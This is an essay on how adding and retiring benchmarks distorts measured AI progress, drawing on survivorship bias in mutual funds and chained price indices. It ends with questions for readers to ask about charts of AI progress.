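Researchers have used records of closed mutual funds to measure how much omitting those funds raises average returns. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, 1997) lists several estimates. Malkiel found that including only funds that survived ten years raised the average by 1.4 percentage points a year. Brown and Goetzmann put the bias at 0.8 points in a ten-year sample, while Elton and his colleagues found between zero and two points. If the true return were 8% a year, a bias of 1.4 points would make $100 appear to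 grow to $246 over ten years instead of $216.

AI researchers can't yet calculate an equivalent figure because abandoned benchmarks, unlike closed funds, don't have complete histories. But a log of old scores would allow an easier check. Brown and Goetzmann found that funds that closed had done worse than average in each of their last three years. Researchers could similarly use the log to check whether scores on abandoned benchmarks had been rising unusually slowly before people stopped reporting them.

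### Link the old tests to the new ones

Statistical offices have the same difficulty when they measure inflation, because shops keep replacing their products. One solution is a chained price index, which measures price changes over short periods and multiplies them together. Suppose a shop sells two phones over three years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old phone | $100 | $90 | not sold |
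| New phone | not sold | $200 | $160 |

The phone on sale in year 1 cost $100 and the one on sale in year 3 cost $160, so comparing them directly gives a price rise of 60%. A chained index instead multiplies the price changes of each phone. The old phone's price fell by 10% in the first interval and the new phone's fell by 20% in the second, so the index falls by 28% (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). It leaves out the jump from $90 to $200 in year 2 because that is a difference between two products, not a change in the price of either.

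The AITG proposal would apply this method to benchmarks by calculating its capability index with both the old and new test sets during a 90-day overlap. If the index averaged 80 on the old set and 50 on the new one, multiplying later scores by 1.6 would remove the sudden drop. Ho and colleagues instead stitch all their benchmarks together at once.

Chained indices can drift away from the true change. *“Chain drift” in the Chained Consumer Price Index* (Cage, Williams and Church, 2021) describes two goods whose prices swap between $1 and $2 every period. One price doubles and the other halves, so a simple average of the price ratios is (2 + 0.5)/2, or 1.25, and the index shows 25% inflation every period. After ten periods it would show prices at more than nine times their starting level, although both prices would be back where they started.

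A better formula avoids that error, and Cage and colleagues found only small drift in the main US chained index. Drift can be much larger with detailed data. In the purchases that Fox and colleagues studied, a monthly chained index fell by 16% over eight years, while an index free of drift rose by 2.5%. One cause is that people stock up during sales and buy less when the price goes back up, so the chained index gives too little weight to the later rise.

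Fox and colleagues avoided drift by comparing all the months with one another at once. This method changes old values whenever new data arrive, which statistical offices usually don't allow for published inflation figures. Joining separately calculated periods avoids the revisions but brings back some drift, and turnover was the strongest predictor of how much drift returned. Someone compiling AI benchmarks has less reason to keep old values fixed and can recalculate the whole series, as long as earlier versions remain available.

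Chaining also can't recover what happened outside the periods it compares. Until recently, US price collectors compared only goods on the shelves in both periods. Erickson and Pakes explain in *An Experimental Component Index for the CPI* that the goods discarded from the comparison were disproportionately obsolete ones with falling prices. New goods can also enter late. Mobile phones went on sale in the United States in 1983, but the US consumer price index did not include them until 1998. If a compiler adds a benchmark two years after its launch, a chained index will miss any gains in those two years unless the compiler also adds the earlier scores.

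### Don't rely on one model as the link

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, linked a changing benchmark through a single AI agent. Their agents write mathematical proofs in Lean and rewrite their own code over 15 generations. The benchmark has 76 tasks, at three levels of difficulty, and changes as the agents improve:

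1. If the best agent in a generation solves more than 30% of the tasks, the system retires up to six tasks that every agent in that generation solved.
2. It replaces each one with another task from the same level, or with one from the next level if the best agent solves at least 70% of the current level.
3. It tests the best agent again on the new set and uses the change in its score to rescale the scores of later agents.

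For example, if the best agent solves 40% of the old set and 32% of the new one, the system multiplies scores on the new set by 40/32, or 1.25. A later agent that solves 36% of the new set then gets a rescaled score of 45%. These multipliers compound over the generations, and the cumulative multiplier reached 3.17.

Li and colleagues also tested selected agents on a fixed set of 244 problems that were not used to choose the agents. These results provide a check on the table's rescaled scores, which are calculated from each agent's raw score and the multiplier for its generation.

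| Agent | Raw score | Multiplier | Rescaled score | Score on the fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 37% | 1.00 | 37% | 12.7% |
| c12 (generation 2) | 61.8% | 1.11 | 69% | 38.9% |
| c52 (generation 9) | 32.9% | 2.07 | 68% | 11.9% |
| c144 (generation 15) | 30.3% | 3.17 | 96% | 45.1% |

The rescaled scores of c12 and c52 are almost equal, but on the fixed test c52 solved less than a third as many problems as c12 and did slightly worse than the starting agent. Some of this mismatch could come from differences between the two sets of tasks, and the study reports only one run. Still, someone who saw only the rescaled scores would have missed the decline.

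Using the best agent as the link can also overstate difficulty, because an agent can come first partly through luck. Suppose its true success rate is 30%, but it scores 33%. If it then scores 30% on a new set of equal difficulty, the multiplier rises by 10% even though the tasks are no harder. The multiplier in the study rose on 11 occasions. An error of 10% each time would have raised it to 1.1¹¹, or 2.85, without any increase in difficulty. This illustrates how quickly small errors can compound. It isn't an estimate of the study's actual error, because the study did add harder tasks.

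It is also impossible to tell from a single model whether the new tests have a steeper slope. A safer link would use several models of different strengths, chosen before anyone sees their scores on the new tests. For prices, Fox and colleagues similarly recommend averaging over several possible linking months, so that one unusual month has less influence.

### Test old models on new benchmarks, and new models on old ones

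Compilers often have to link new benchmarks to old ones by testing older models themselves, because developers rarely run their old models on new benchmarks. Testing a fixed group of ten older models on each new benchmark would cost much less than filling in every missing score, but ten models could be too few to detect a modest change in the trend's slope.

Developers can withdraw models that they run on their own servers, so some old models are no longer available. Downloadable models are safer for linking old and new benchmarks, but they may not include the strongest models of their time. Early models may also be unable to process the long documents or use the tools that a new benchmark requires.

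Even when an old model can take the test, its score may contain little information. If it solves none of 41 problems, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%. On a benchmark with slope 4, the difference between success rates of 0.1% and 7% equals about two years of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues estimated.

Testing new models on old benchmarks has the opposite problem, because the models may all score close to the maximum. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) measures this clustering by the standard deviation of scores among models from the same period. New models may also have seen the answers to a public test during training, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. Keeping some questions private from the start lets later testers check for this.

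### Recalculate the trend under other rules

A compiler can also show how much a trend depends on the rules for including benchmarks by calculating it under different rules. One version might remove tests only when models saturate them, and another might remove any test with no new results for a year. In the earlier example with slow, medium and fast benchmarks, changing only when benchmarks left the dataset moved the measured pace from 0.18 to 0.75 logits a year. A range this wide would give readers reason not to rely on any single estimate.

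Another version of the dataset should use only benchmarks chosen before the period under study. Old editions of Stanford's AI Index would be a useful source, because they record which benchmarks the editors thought important at the time. A researcher could take the list from the 2023 edition and test newer models on every benchmark on it. This avoids choosing benchmarks with hindsight, but many scores would now be near the maximum, so the trend could be too noisy to show whether progress sped up.

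Stable rankings are not enough to show that a trend is reliable, because a trend depends on the size of the gaps as well as the order. For example, Zhu and colleagues varied the threshold below which their index of benchmark quality ignores differences between scores. The new rankings of benchmarks had a correlation of at least 0.958 with the original one, but the gaps between benchmarks could still have changed.

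*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) adjusts the price of AI services for changes in capability. Its plan for checking the capability scale was published in advance. One exclusion from the scale's reference points cut the capability part of the index to 52% of its value with all of them included under one way of handling measurement error, and to 47% under another. The paper concludes that agreement on rankings does not justify claims about levels or increases.

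Publishing the alternative rules before calculating the results also prevents a compiler from trying many versions and reporting only the most striking one.

### Measure something with its own units

Some measures use units that are meaningful without a statistical model. An hour of human work, an inflation-adjusted dollar or one error in a hundred invoices means the same thing in 2026 as in 2023. METR's time horizon uses such a unit, but when METR changed its task suite, the results showed that the choice of tasks can still alter the measured pace of progress.

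The mix of tasks also affects the measured cost per completed task. Suppose a model costs $1 per attempt on short tasks and succeeds 90% of the time, but costs $20 per attempt on long tasks and succeeds 40% of the time. If 90 of 100 tasks are short, the total cost is $290 for 85 completed tasks, or $3.41 each. If only 50 are short, the total is $1,050 for 65 completed tasks, or $16.15 each. The cost per completed task rises almost fivefold, although the model and its prices have not changed.

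Adjusting the price for task difficulty or model quality requires another scale, which has the same problems. *The Price of Intelligence* found that its data did not establish that the quality-adjusted price per completed task had fallen.

Error rates from real work can change for similar reasons. If a company gives its AI system harder jobs as it improves, the error rate may stay at 5% for years while the system gets much better. Sampling tasks from real work makes the measure more relevant, but some jobs must stay the same to measure how the system has changed.

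### Questions to ask about a chart of AI progress

1. Which benchmarks does the chart use at the start, and which at the end? If they differ, look for models that took both sets.
2. Who chose the benchmarks, and when? Tests chosen after the scores were known are weaker evidence about the pace of progress.
3. What happened to the benchmarks that left? Without a list, there is no way to tell whether the compiler removed mostly solved tests or ones on which models had stalled.
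4. What does one step on the vertical axis mean? A straight line shows steady progress only if the steps are equal.
5. Did the tests, scoring or testing conditions change near a bend in the line? If so, look for the same bend on tests that stayed the same.
6. Does the trend remain when the compiler uses different entry and exit rules? A chart with only one version leaves this open.
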